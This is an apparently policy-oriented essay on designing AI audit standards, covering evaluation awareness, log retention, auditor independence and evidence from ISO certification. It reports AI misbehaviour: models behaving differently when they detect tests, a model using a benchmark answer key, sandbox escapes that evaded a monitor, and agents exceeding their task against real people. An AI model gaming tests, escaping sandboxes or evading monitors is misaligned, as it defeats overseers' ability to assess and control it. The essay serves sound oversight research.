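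*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 smaller open-weight models, 24 of which could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the researchers told models that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they told them that the situation was real. The models may therefore have been reacting to the apparent stakes as much as to the test. One Gemma model that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance once the researchers separated a prompt's purpose from its formatting.

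At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and no standard could apply a single correction to every score.

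*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under realistic ones, and proves that it can't be inferred from an average score. Suppose half the scenarios in a benchmark look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model refuses every harmful request in the test-like half and none in the other, while a second model refuses half in each. Both score 50%, but the first would refuse no harmful requests in ordinary use.

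The gap can also let a model pass when it should fail. In an example from the same paper, a standard allows a model to scheme (covertly work against its instructions) in at most 10% of cases, and the tests find a rate of 5%. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use would be 25%. Tightening the limit to 5% wouldn't help, because the model would still pass.

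Vishwarupe and colleagues want auditors to repeat a sample of each test under realistic conditions, on the same version of the model, and report both results. If nobody can build a realistic version, the auditor should call the claim undetermined. This will happen quite often, since an elaborate red-team scenario may have no counterpart in ordinary use. Auditors could also study how models behave with real customers but, as Krywko reports, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce points out that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

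Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that builds a working exploit during a test has that ability whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that fails may have held back. A standard could therefore require safeguards after a dangerous result without accepting a reassuring result as enough to clear the model. Auditors would still need to check how the model got its result. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

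### How quickly do methods go out of date?

Some findings go out of date quickly. peralice published a post on models that kept cheating even in obvious tests, and four days later found that Fable 5.2 was an exception. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

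AISI's results raise similar doubts about methods that auditors might want to make compulsory, such as reading a model's written reasoning. Without writing out any steps, earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes, so it can do much more thinking that no auditor will see.

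Another method uses software to monitor an agent's actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a version of the model without its usual safeguards and excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Even so, a rule that had accepted such monitoring for earlier models would now need revision.

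Formal standards bodies can't move as fast as a single organisation in charge of its own rules. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write, and ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most of the work could resume.

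A log that names the model and its settings will still be useful after everyone has abandoned the test that produced it. The first issue of the medical journal NEJM AI appeared in January 2024, but *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that authors had submitted manuscripts in early 2023, when GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4 were the frontier models. Readers can allow for such a delay if the authors record those details.

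### Did certification change what companies did?

The best available evidence on box-ticking comes from older management standards. As with ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers for ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environment) check a company's management system, not its results. Certification is voluntary, and better-run companies may be more likely to apply, so researchers have to separate this from the effect of certification.

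In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that hadn't. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

Philippe Barla's 2007 study of ISO 14001 used monthly data from 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec. After certification, one measure of water pollution, the oxygen used up as the waste decays, fell by about 9% on average. Discharges of suspended solids and waste water didn't fall. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's 2005 study of about 3,700 American facilities found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. A 2011 study by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann helps to explain the uneven results. Certified facilities varied in how well they put the standard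 into practice, and those that did it badly performed worse environmentally than those that did it well.

These are modest effects, and matching can't rule out every difference between companies that seek certificates and companies that don't. Levine and Toffel, with Matthew Johnson, later used a stronger design to study random inspections by California's workplace safety regulator. Injuries at the inspected companies fell by 9.4% compared with eligible companies the regulator hadn't chosen, and injury costs fell by 26%. The two California studies covered different companies, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an unrequested inspection with legal force can improve safety more than a certificate. An AI standard that ended in a certificate might improve a developer's organisation without making its models much safer.

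A badly written rule may change even less. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) gives the example of New York City's law on audits of automated hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report didn't prove that an employer had broken the law.

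Gaming is a separate danger from box-ticking. It mainly threatens published tests with a fixed pass mark, because a developer can train towards them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a mixture of secret, regularly refreshed and automatically generated tests that "degrade at different rates". Vishwarupe and colleagues also favour rotating methods over a single permanent test. A developer could game a record-keeping rule only by omitting or falsifying records, which is riskier than training towards a test.

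### Do the costs favour large companies?

BSA (2024), a software trade group, argues that internal assessments are more cost-effective than outside audits, which matters most to smaller companies, and keep trade secrets from third parties. Its members would have to pay for outside audits, but there is independent evidence that regulation can favour the biggest companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, which increased market concentration by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

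For frontier AI, how heavy the cost of an audit would be depends largely on who has to comply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost up to $600,000, which is 6% of revenue for a company earning $10 million and 0.12% for one earning $500 million. The American state laws apply their main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. This removes most of the objection about cost, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support outside assessment with grants and competitions, and some of that money could help fill this gap by paying for audits of small developers.

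### Which rules are ready?

Waiting would not by itself produce the missing evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Another two years of testing on those terms would mostly produce scores that nobody can compare. California's SB 53 rests on similar reasoning, since it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

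A first standard could therefore specify what developers record and report, and leave the choice of tests open. Each rule could have an expiry date, so that an obsolete requirement lapses unless somebody justifies keeping it. Frequent renewal would make long-term planning harder and give companies more chances to lobby, so short expiry periods make more sense for test methods than for record-keeping.

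| Item | Ready now | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Log retention | A minimum period, with the model version on every log | A rule on which informal experiments count as tests |
| Reporting of test conditions | Version, safeguards, attempts, computing budget and scoring rules | A standard correction for test recognition |
| Incident reports | Common fields for the basic facts | A common scale for the severity of near misses |
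| Auditor independence | Bans on ownership and on pay that depends on the findings; disclosure of past and future jobs | A way to stop auditors worrying about future access |
| Capability thresholds | Publication of each developer's threshold before testing | A common score that clears a model for release |

Log retention is the easiest standard to defend. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth incident of unauthorised access, which dated from January. A developer that deleted its test logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence. Storage is also cheap. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic then searched took up a megabyte, keeping them all at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $9,600 a month. Customers' conversations need a different rule because keeping them for years would harm people's privacy.

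Developers already know the conditions of their own tests, so reporting them requires little new science. They can choose from several formats, including STREAM and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), and the American testing centre CAISI published draft guidance in January 2026. The form should also record whether the model appeared to recognise the test and how its behaviour changed, information that cheema found largely missing from Anthropic's latest system card.

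Incident reports can begin with facts that any company should have, such as the model version, what the model accessed, who was harmed and how staff found out. How staff found out matters because detection is imperfect. AISI, for example, treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Governments could use the same form even while they disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report.

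On auditor independence, more than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no reward should depend on the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's older standard, AEF-1, is weaker than it looks. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the developer and pending job offers. A revision could easily cover both, but removing an evaluator's fear of losing access after a harsh report would be harder.

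Capability thresholds are the least ready to be standardised. Developers measure danger against different baselines, their scores depend heavily on elicitation, and a model that detects a test may not show its full capabilities. A standard could still require each developer to publish its own threshold before testing and add safeguards if the model exceeds it. Without a common limit, a developer could set its threshold far too high. Publication would let outsiders see this but not stop the release.

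CDT warns that outside assessors may overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The proposed rules would make the first mistake if they covered only released models, since the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased one. They would make the second if the incident form were limited to catastrophes and had no place for harms such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

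The third check is the hardest to pass, because a company could present complete records as proof that its model is safe. Every audit report under such a standard should state that it covers the records, not the model's safety. Findings also need consequences. Miranda Bogen, who helped write CDT's article and used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A modest way to do this would be to give a developer 30 days to answer each finding in public, and to require it to fix missing logs or undisclosed test conditions before its next release.
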